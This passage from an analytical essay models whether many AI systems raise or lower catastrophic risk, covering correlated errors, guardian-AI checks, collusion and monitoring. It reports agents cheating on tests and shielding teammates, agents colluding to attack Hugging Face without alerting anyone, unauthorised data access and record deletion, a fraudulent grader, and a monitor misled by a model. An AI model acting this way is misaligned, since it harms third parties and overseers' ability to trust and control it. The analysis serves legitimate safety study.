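With c = 0.05, the total never returns to p. It falls to about 2.6p at 40 systems and then grows in proportion to n, because the defenders have already stopped nearly everything they can and each new system adds more unstoppable failures. Multiple systems can be as safe as one only if c is below about 0.015. At c = 0.01, the total is below p only between 42 and 99 systems. So with many systems, a small change in c can affect the total more than a large change in q.

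The model understates the benefit of AI systems because it leaves out dangers that exist without them. Suppose that human attackers pose a risk of 1 per cent a year, that each AI system stops a fraction q of one tenth of their attacks and of other systems' failures, and that each system's own risk, p, is 0.05 per cent a year. The first system then removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and adds 0.05. Ten systems reduce the total to 0.54 per cent. The first system lowers the total if q times the outside danger is greater than p, which is more likely when the outside danger is large.

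### Arguments for many systems

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024 that if somebody builds a badly behaved AI, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He wanted developers to release their models openly, so that progress would be as fast as possible and bad actors would always trail behind.

The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, so many people have powerful weapons despite the police's legal monopoly. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a gunman kills a few people before the police arrive, and society survives even when they arrive late. If a single failure to stop a bad AI is enough for a catastrophe, the good AIs have to succeed every time.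 LeCun's answer also assumes a high q by describing the good AIs as "smarter".

He seems to rely at least as much on a low p. In the same interview he said that nobody would build a drive to dominate into an AI, and cited a RAND study which found that the systems of the time did not help people plan biological attacks, though he accepted that future systems are "a different story". In *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), a transcript of his keynote at a United Nations event, he calls the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compares limits on access to limits on the printing press. He wants many systems mainly for the sake of cultural and political diversity, and he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the concentration of power in a few companies is a bigger danger than any other. All of these claims are compatible with a low q.

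Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more detailed proposal for raising q in *d/acc* (2025). He argues for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He wants tools that keep people safe even if neither good people nor good AIs are in charge.

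*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies this to a scenario in which a hostile AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin thinks cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, though he gives a range of 10 to 20. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop measles from spreading, though the tenfold cut at the low end of his range would be too small.

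Air filters work without having to detect an attacker or choose a side. They can also reduce the damage from failures that no AI would have stopped, so they affect c as well as q. But they remove only a fixed share of the danger, so a defence that makes nine out of ten otherwise unstoppable attacks fail can offset at most a tenfold increase in the number of attacks.

Buterin favours having several strong developers because he thinks defence fails when one gets far ahead. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second strongest can at least install sensors and filters in buildings. He also expects software defence to win eventually, because developers with good bug-finding AI could fix every serious flaw before releasing a program. He still supports slowing the arrival of superintelligence, and suggests that governments should be able to cut the world's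 computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

### Safety in numbers

Another hope is that some systems will turn out well by luck. *The polarity problem* points out that with a single superintelligence, the chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that it is aligned (that its goals match what people want). With many, humanity may survive even if most are misaligned, as long as a "critical mass" is on its side. *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* adds that the aligned systems would work toward the same goals, while the misaligned ones would each have different goals.

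Whether more systems help depends on the critical mass, the number of aligned systems needed to protect humanity. Suppose that each system independently has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned. With one system, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of being protected. With 100 systems, the chance is 99 per cent if 20 aligned ones are enough, but only about 2 per cent if 40 are needed. Large numbers of independent systems make the outcome more certain, whether it is good or bad. If the systems are all aligned or all misaligned because developers trained them in the same way, the chance stays at 30 per cent however many there are.

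Some people would go further and design the balance of power, as a constitution does. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes "AI checks and balances", in which AI systems criticise and supervise one another so that human interests win even if no single system is safe. A more ambitious proposal, sometimes called power distribution, would have separate organisations train several guardian AIs of similar strength. The guardians would watch one another, and none could take a major action without the others' agreement.

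If there are five AI guardians, an action needs three votes, and each guardian independently has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that bad guardians hold a majority is 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single guardian. The risk falls because the voting rule means a catastrophe needs three failures instead of one. But a flaw with a 5 per cent chance of affecting all five at once would put the risk back above 5 per cent. The guardians might also separately arrive at similar plans for gaining influence, or shut one another down over false alarms. When they disagree, people have to decide which to believe, and a very capable system may be the best at persuading them.

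Even badly flawed AIs might protect people by competing with each other. An AI that wants the world for itself has to defeat other AIs with different goals as well as humanity. Waiting makes it stronger, but also gives people time to build more rivals. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles each year. Suppose also that the number of AIs with such ambitions triples each year, and that each is equally likely to beat the others. The AI's chance of taking over the world then falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent after a year and 0.44 per cent after two. Its best plan is to attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail. If the number of AIs grows by only half each year, it does better to wait until it is sure of beating humanity.

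*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes a related point from Toby Ord. If a model knows that its developer will replace it within months, it may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. People would then see failed attacks while the attackers were still weak. But with enough attempts, one would probably succeed, so early attacks make the world safer only if people respond to the first few.

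### Arguments against

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the simplest argument that more AI systems raise the total in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. If a recipe for a rogue AI becomes generally accessible, "one or a few genocidal humans" are enough to cause a catastrophe, because a sufficiently capable AI could look for ways to kill everyone for anyone who asked. These people are Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, with an AI in place of the bomb made of glass and metal.

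Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Bengio's new research has improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". But a safe design would not remove this danger. Bengio had already written in his essay that people might learn to build safe superintelligent AI, but that it was unclear how to prevent others from building dangerous ones. The simple version of his argument leaves out defenders, so it is incomplete without a reason to think they would fail.

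*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure, and many viruses have no cure. Power grids and water systems often run software that stays unpatched for years, because operators cannot switch the system off or because the software's developer no longer exists. Defenders have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never worked well enough to change the balance.

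Their argument concerns both what AI can do today and which systems are worth attacking. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. Buterin's hope of finding every bug before release may therefore be realistic for new software but do little to protect a thirty-year-old water plant.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that fear of losing a race might lead state officials to accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of a self-improving AI. If three powers each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27 per cent. For comparison, they recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

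Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, and they think adding more AIs does not produce defenders. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare having AIs check each other to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in rival factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths realise they can take the treasure chest the rewards come from.

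Yudkowsky and Soares add that monitoring is most likely to fail when it matters most. If humans are about to get an aligned superintelligence, the misaligned AIs helping to build it will never have another chance at power, so they have a strong reason to cooperate with each other. They also argue that it is hard to choose a monitor, because it must be clever enough to detect the other AI's tricks but not clever enough to be dangerous itself.

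Lukas Finnveden makes a similar prediction in the discussion below Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another commenter, GideonF, replies that this is not certain, because one of three such AIs might prefer to help humanity defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of all future resources, instead of taking a third. Thane Ruthenis answers that humans could not enforce the bargain, so the AI would break it as soon as it had won.

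That answer is persuasive for an AI far more capable than any human institution. It is weaker for systems that still depend on people for electricity and repairs, and monitoring would be most useful for those systems. Collusion is more a reason to expect q to fall as AI improves than to think q is already zero.

Collusion also affects the total, and the effect depends on whether defenders stand aside independently or together. If each potential defender has an even chance of standing aside, independently of the others, q falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The peak roughly doubles to 7.5p, and it takes about 89 systems to bring the total back down to p. If all the defenders stand aside together in one case out of twenty, those cases count toward c, and no number of systems will bring the total back to p.

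### What decides whether a defender succeeds

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario Buterin criticises, agrees that a friendly AI could prepare for any particular attack. But he thinks it would still lose if it were six months behind its enemy, because the enemy might use a method the defenders had not thought of or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson replies that a six-month gap should not be decisive, because building physical defences and carrying out an AI takeover would both take years.

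They partly disagree about the kind of attack. A six-month gap might not matter against an AI that needs its own factories before it can do without people, but it would matter a great deal against one that can break into every important computer in a week. The same pair of systems can therefore have a high q for one danger and a low q for another.

An attacker can choose the method with the lowest q. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states this as a "single domain theorem", under which an attacker who can win in one domain defeats the whole defence if winning there is enough for a takeover. If defenders stopped 90 per cent of cyberattacks, 90 per cent of attempts at mass persuasion and half of biological attacks, an attacker who knew this would use biology and succeed half the time. Averaging the three figures would put the defenders' success rate at 77 per cent, which is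 far too high. The post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present and computer security as moderately favouring them, though it calls these ratings speculative.

Defenders also have to obey the law. A rogue AI can break into servers, steal money and hire people to work for it. An AI that follows its owner's instructions generally cannot shut down somebody else's system without permission, even if it detects the danger, because its owner would be liable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one. Governments could give police or military AIs wider powers, but the safety of those AIs would then matter even more. However, lawful defenders may have more money, public trust and cooperation from the authorities.

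A new system also adds little protection if it has to share resources with the existing ones. Suppose the world has a fixed number of computers and experts for defence, so that doubling the number of systems halves each one's q. With 20 systems and a q of 0.1, a failure has a 14 per cent chance of escaping. With 100 systems and a q of 0.02, the chance is still 14 per cent, but the total rises from 2.7p to 13.5p. Adding systems reduces the risk only if they bring additional resources for defence.

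A system must also detect an attack to stop it. A monitor might easily spot a break-in but find it very hard to spot poor-quality research. Kokotajlo suggests that a misaligned AI could run many impressive safety projects but leave out, or do badly, the ones that would have stopped it. Davidson thinks human experts could make their own list of promising projects and become suspicious if the AI never thought of the best ones. Kokotajlo doubts this would persuade enough people, since people rarely agree on which projects a company should pursue.

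### The "redundant alignment" model

The basic model gives every system the same capability. The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* lets capability vary. It models a scenario in which people make many instances of a superhuman AI, tell each to look after a different person, and rely on them to restrain any instance that goes out of control. Each AI has a randomly drawn capability and a chance p of going out of control. The others can shut down an out-of-control AI if their combined capability exceeds its own.

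How their strengths combine makes a very large difference:

- **No cooperation.** The group is only as strong as its best member, so a rogue AI escapes if it is the most capable of all. If p is the same for everyone, the risk is p whatever the number of AIs. A given AI has a 1/n chance of being the strongest, which is exactly the break-even point of the 1/n test.
- **Perfect cooperation.** The group's strength is the sum of its members' capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the risk works out at p/2 with three AIs, p/24 with five and practically nothing with ten.
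- **Costly cooperation.** Working together wastes some effort. At the middle of the post's range for this cost, 100 equally capable AIs are only as strong as ten that cooperate perfectly.

If more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong, adding AIs without cooperation raises the risk, because the strongest AI in a large group tends to be stronger than the strongest in a small one. This fits Kokotajlo's view that misalignment may be acceptable in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones.

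The post assumes the defenders are at a disadvantage because a rogue AI can hide its intentions until the best moment. In the typical case, the defenders need about 2.7 times the rogue's capability to stop it. The average p is 5 per cent. All these inputs are the blogger's guesses. Early on, before capabilities have spread out much, the simulated chance of catastrophe with ten AIs is at most 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With 200 AIs it is at most 1 per cent.

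The result for ten AIs is less encouraging than it looks, because the post's assumptions about p alone already give a single AI a 95 per cent upper limit of just under 15 per cent. Ten AIs may do better than one on average, but they hardly improve the bad cases. Protection against those cases appears only somewhere between ten and 200 AIs.

The benefit of having many AIs then shrinks. The post assumes that each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, so AIs that have had more improvements pull further ahead. Early on, the best of 200 AIs is typically about a third more capable than the second best, but in the post's later scenario it is typically two to three times as capable. The others can no longer reliably restrain it, and a risk above 10 per cent remains quite likely even with 200 AIs. The post recommends redundancy for the early period of superhuman AI but warns that its value could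 fall quickly.

The model is too optimistic in two ways. It assumes that rogue AIs never help one another, though Yudkowsky and Soares worry that they might. It also assumes that instances of the same AI go wrong independently, though copies are likely to share any flaw that came from their training. But the model may be too pessimistic in assuming that AIs improve in a way that widens the gap between them. If the leaders' discoveries spread quickly to everyone else, as Buterin wants, the gap might not grow and redundancy would last longer.

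### Copies, models and users

People who disagree about "more AI" often mean different things by it. A company can run more copies of one model, developers can train more distinct models, or more people can gain access to existing models. Each kind of increase needs its own 1/n test.

| What increases | New chances of failure | New defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Accidents and misuse by users, but not a new draw of the model's values | Useful against accidents, weak against a flaw that the copies share |
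| Distinct models | A new draw of values for each model, as well as accidents and misuse | Useful if their flaws differ and their strengths are similar |
| People with access | Every new user's motives and mistakes | Useful if ordinary users can protect themselves or others |

**More copies** of a model add little to the danger from bad values, because all the copies have the same values. They are also the least useful guards against this danger, because a copy may side with an attacker that shares its values. Copies are much better at catching one another's accidental errors, as long as whatever misled one does not also mislead the rest.

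**More distinct models** give the best chance of independent defenders, and most arguments for checks and balances rely on this. But they also bring new chances of failure, and companies train their models with similar methods and data. Abram Demski makes this objection to Buterin, adding that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies might not produce a real balance of power. Researchers can measure how different the models are.

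To lower the total, a new model also has to be strong enough to help stop a catastrophe. A model from a developer two years behind the leader might add little danger of a takeover, but it could hardly stop one either. It could still help somebody make a pathogen, so for that danger it would raise n without raising q.

**When more people have access**, a lower total is hardest to achieve. If a million people can each use a model to cause a catastrophe, the total is lower than for one such person only if fewer than one attempt in a million gets past everybody else, so c, the share of attempts that nobody can stop, must also be below one in a million. A defence that fails once in a thousand times would be excellent by most standards, but it would leave the total a thousand times higher than for a single user. Widening access from experts to the general public would also raise p, if Amodei is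 right about experts' motives.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their advice on this difference. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider the question debatable. Yet they do not want a single country to control advanced AI. Their plan relies on rival states sabotaging any project that threatens to dominate the others, so it has a few powerful actors check one another while keeping the technology away from terrorists.

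Like them, Buterin wants several strong developers and treats a runaway leader as the main danger. But he thinks that releasing models openly spreads the means of defence, while they think it mostly spreads the means of attack. The evidence currently favours restriction for biological weapons, because a virus can be released long before cities have installed the air filters and sensors that would stop it. Wide access is much easier to justify for finding flaws in software that developers can update within days, because the people who want to fix a program usually outnumber those who would use the model to attack it.

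## Checking that judgement against shared failures and recent incidents

Whether extra AI systems lower the total risk depends on how often they fail together and how often one of them stops another in time. Nobody has measured either for catastrophes, but researchers have measured both for smaller failures, such as wrong answers, software bugs and cheating on tests. The incidents of 2026 add some evidence from real systems.

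### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a second set of about 14,000. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, since any two good models will agree on many right answers. In the first set, pairs agreed on average 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Each question in the second set had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but pairs agreed on average 60 per cent of the time.

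Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. After adjusting for other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first set, and 2 points more often in the second. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although no public statement links the two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.83 between their errors, or 0.60 to 0.69 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

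How similarly two models write may be a better guide to whether they fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much structure each pair's answers shared. Pairs that shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the link was modest. Groups of five models chosen to be as different as possible by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is real but small, given that these were the most varied groups the 38 models could supply.

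The evidence on capability is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. If that also held for spotting attacks, the best defending models would tend to miss the same attacks. But mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern. If the key were wrong on 5 per cent of questions and a model answered those correctly, they would make up half of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90 per cent, but only an eighth for one that scores 60 per cent. Accurate models would then seem to share errors because their correct answers to the same questions were marked wrong.

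The results for computer code are partly different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models fail on the same inputs much more often than they would if their failures were independent, but that stronger models' failures resemble other models' failures less. Stronger models avoid the simple errors that the others share, but consistently repeat errors of their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) probably describes the same experiment, with 12 models and 224 problems. It found that a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

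Copies of one model are the least independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model forecast 50 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. If r is the correlation between each pair's errors, n forecasters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n - 1)r) independent ones, so these ten were equivalent to about 1.4. Together they were right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

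Some of these correlations overstate how much the models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. By this measure, two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. For a group of defenders, though, the reason for the correlation hardly matters, because an attack that is hard for every system to notice gets past all of them, whether they share a flaw or the attack is well hidden.

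### What the correlation costs

Suppose that each of two AI monitors misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent. With a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9,

which comes to 6.4 per cent if r is 0.6, near the bottom of the range for the small models' estimates. The second monitor then removes about a third of the attacks that got past the first, instead of nine tenths.

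Further monitors add even less. Five independent monitors would all miss one attack in 100,000. If r is 0.6 and the chance of a miss varies between attacks according to a beta distribution (a standard choice for an unknown probability), all five miss about 3.6 per cent of attacks. In the earlier model of failures and defenders, the total risk would then be lowest with three systems, at about a fifth of the risk from one. It would rise slowly as more systems were added and exceed the risk from one at about 375. With monitors this good, a few systems are still much safer than one, but safety keeps growing with numbers only if the correlation is well below those in the studies of wrong answers.

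No study has measured r for AI monitors facing a dangerous attack, and errors on test questions are an uncertain substitute. They are most informative about honest oversights, since a model that misreads a piece of code when writing a program may well misread it when checking someone else's. They are less informative about deliberate harm, because a model that gets a test question wrong isn't deciding to do harm and has nothing to gain from hiding its mistake. Models that know and overlook the same things could still differ greatly in what they are willing to do. Tieman and Markou leave agents that use tools and work together to future research.

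### Whether AI agents report one another

They do differ greatly in one experiment on cheating. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*) put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three, with every agent in a team running on the same model. Each agent got a programming task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. A scripted fourth teammate then wrote that it had cheated or that it had reported the problem honestly, or it wrote nothing.

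The experiment covered seven models. Two Claude models never cheated in 360 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in all 180 of its attempts. For this kind of behaviour, copies of one model nearly always acted the same way, so their attempts were close to a single draw, as expected from the argument about shared values. Models from different developers behaved very differently, which suggests that mixing models does more to prevent shared failures than the studies of wrong answers indicated.

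When the teammate admitted cheating, 30 per cent of agents mentioned it in their final report to the user. The two Claude models did so in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent for the other five models together, and wrote roughly 108 of the 126 reports that mentioned the cheating. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message and so had nothing to report. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat made no reliable difference to reporting.

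A single system that reports 90 per cent of misconduct is about as effective as 37 systems that each report 6 per cent, even if the 37 act independently. The average willingness to report is therefore a poor guide to how much misconduct a group will report, and the group's size is an even worse one. In this experiment, the models that reported cheating were also the ones that did not cheat. A group made up only of the other models would have had the most misconduct and almost no reporting.

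Teammates also changed what some agents did. With a silent teammate, 78 per cent of DeepSeek agents cheated, compared with 98 per cent when the teammate admitted cheating and 45 per cent when it said it had reported the problem. Several agents justified their cheating as "the team norm". One system's behaviour can therefore raise or lower the chance that others fail, much as one person's attack can inspire others. Models that already consistently cheated or consistently stayed honest hardly changed their behaviour.

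An agent may also shield another agent rather than just stay silent. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 include models protecting another model against their user's instructions. These cases show that shielding can happen, but not how often.

The largest real example of agents failing to report one another occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, many of them with impossible tasks, and had meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and about 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Of the 533 in contact while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent took part. Many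 noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

If these had been 1,200 independent chances to raise the alarm, the rule of three would put the probability of an alert below 0.25 per cent per agent. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on one model, and they were reading one another's messages, so the evidence is closer to one bad outcome than to 1,200 independent ones. The agents were also a self-selected group that had looked for ways to cheat, and some saw no obvious way to reach a person. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, every agent had to write a report anyway, so it was easy to be honest.

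The investigation may itself have had a shared failure, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the material, which was too much for them to read. They said they could not rule out that it had lied to or misled them, though they did not notice any case of this.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest cases happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with someone else's cryptocurrency.

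AI systems meant to catch such behaviour did not always do so. In the hospital case, the model grading the agent's work marked some of its answers as correct and did not consistently flag what the agent had done. In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

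Anthropic considers four earlier incidents more serious. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. In one incident, a model deleted a company's records. Another happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Detection that slow would rarely catch a fast attack in time. Suppose the time to detection follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The chance of detecting an attack before it finishes is then 63 per cent if the attack takes 60 days, but under 2 per cent if it takes one day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread widely through its systems within about a day. The company locked out the last of them about a day later, but most had already stopped by then, probably because some outside process had ended their runs.

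The published delays may make defenders look worse than they are. If a monitor stops an agent at once, there is usually no incident to publish. The list leaves out many of these successes, so it doesn't show what share of failures defenders catch in time.

Anthropic has tried to measure that share by testing its monitors on past incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most because it accepted the model's claim that its target was only a simulation. This is a small but direct example of a correlated failure, in which the monitor made the same mistake as the system it was watching. Anthropic already knew what to look for in these incidents, so the successes are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one.

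### Why nineteen cases do not give a rate

The number of published incidents equals the number of runs multiplied by the share that went wrong, the share of those that somebody found, and the share of those found that the company disclosed. Nineteen cases would be about one in 53,000 if there were a million runs, or about one in 53 million if there were a billion. If the number of runs grew tenfold while each became five times safer, the count would still double.

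The number of recorded incidents can also change with how people search for incidents and disclose them. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the six cases OpenAI published in September were the first under a new disclosure framework. A company that adopts such a framework will appear to have more incidents than one that discloses nothing.

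Anthropic's four serious incidents are unusually informative because it published the size of its searches. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found the fourth in records it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million records of all kinds and found nothing else as severe. In one incident, Claude attacked the same target in four runs of the same test, so the four incidents involved seven runs.

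| What counts as a chance to fail | How often it went wrong |
|---|---|
| Any of the 481 million records | 7 runs, or about 1 in 69 million |
| One of the 141,000 test runs in the first search | 6 runs, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| A simulated repeat of the most worrying incident, with the same model | about 80% of repeats |

All three figures describe the same tendency. The first is tiny because most of the records come from runs in which a model had little opportunity to attack anyone, while the last assumes that the opportunity has already arisen. An estimate of future risk needs the number of such opportunities as well as the chance of failure in each. Multiplying the last figure by the total number of runs would greatly overstate the risk, and using the first for a system that regularly does hacking work with internet access would dangerously understate it.

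The seven runs were also not independent failures, because all of them took place in tests that one outside partner had built with a fault that left the internet connection open. Anthropic points out that fixing that fault would have prevented all seven. Newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated repeats, so another setup mistake could produce another cluster of failures.

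A good record on one test may not carry over to other kinds of temptation. In the cheating experiment, Claude models never cheated on the programming tasks and usually reported a teammate who did, yet in these incidents other Claude models attacked real companies.

### More attacks, limited damage

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks mainly to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

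The severity of each attack does not seem to have risen in the same way. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would lack without them. The attacks were still damaging, and they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Martin reports that the agency thinks AI leaves less margin for error for organisations that neglect the basics, but does not think it has made established security practices obsolete.

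The chance of a catastrophe depends on how dangerous each attack is as well as on the number of attacks. Suppose there are 100 attacks a month, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the total chance is 0.01 per cent a month. If the number of attacks rises to 800 because beginners with no chance of causing a catastrophe have joined in, the total stays at 0.01 per cent. If the newcomers are as dangerous as the original attackers, it rises to 0.08 per cent. If the number stays at 100 but better tools make each attack a hundred times as dangerous, it rises to about 1 per cent.

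The last case may deserve the most attention. On 1 December 2026, a week after describing tools that added no new capability, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the title of its November announcement. The limited damage of autumn 2026 is therefore good evidence about the tools attackers were using then, but much weaker evidence about what the same attackers could do with the strongest models.

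## Choosing which factor to reduce

More attacks and more dangerous attacks raise the total in the same way, and a measure against either one lowers it in the same way. The cumulative hazard is a product of five factors:

H is the number of actors multiplied by the chance that each tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, the share of successes that become catastrophic, and the number of years exposed.

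Suppose 100,000 people could release a dangerous pathogen. Each year one in 10,000 of them tries, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and one release in five becomes a catastrophe. H is then 0.1 after one year and 5 after fifty. Halving any of the five factors halves H, but how much this lowers the chance of a catastrophe depends on how large H was before.

| H before | Chance of catastrophe before | Chance after halving H | Percentage points gained |
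|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% | 17 |
| 1.39 | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7 |

Halving H raises the chance of survival by e^(-H/2) - e^(-H). This gain is largest when H is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, where the chance of survival rises from a quarter to a half. The gain is small when H is much lower, because there is little risk to remove, and when H is much higher, because a catastrophe is still very likely after H is halved.

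Halving the number of actors halves H only if the people who lose access are, on average, as dangerous as those who keep it. In Righetti's baseline for lone biological attackers, people without doctorates make up four fifths of those capable but only a quarter of the risk. Denying access to all of them would therefore reduce the risk by a quarter, which is less than the three-eighths reduction from halving the risk posed by people with doctorates.

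### Modest measures in a very dangerous world

In the fifty-year example, halving one factor lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points, to about 92 per cent. Because cuts to different factors multiply, halving all five divides H by 32, to 0.16, and lowers the chance by 85 points, to 14 per cent. Someone who judged each measure alone might reject all five because each appears to achieve little.

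A modest measure also tends to delay catastrophe. Halving the hazard rate from 0.1 to 0.05 a year doubles the median time to catastrophe from about 7 years to 14. If a vaccine or some other lasting protection ends the danger after ten years, halving the rate raises the chance of surviving until then from 37 to 61 per cent, a gain of 24 percentage points. If the danger lasts for fifty years, the gain is 7.5 points.

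In a note, Bostrom applies this reasoning to scientists who say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. He argues that a scientist's work would be a waste of effort if it made no difference to the date of a discovery. If it does make a difference, even a month could matter. If the pathogen in the example arrives a month later and the protection stays on schedule, the chance of survival rises from 36.8 to 37.1 per cent. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, that increase would save about 25 million lives on average. There is no gain if the protection also arrives a month later.

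### Bostrom's four options

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world, that is, to stop a vulnerability from leading to an actual catastrophe. Each works mainly on one or two of the factors:

1. **Restrict technological development.** Fewer actors get the means, or they get them later.
2. **Change people's motives.** Each actor is less likely to try.
3. **Establish extremely effective preventive policing.** Attempts are less likely to succeed.
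4. **Establish effective global governance.** States are less likely to attack, and no country is left without effective policing.

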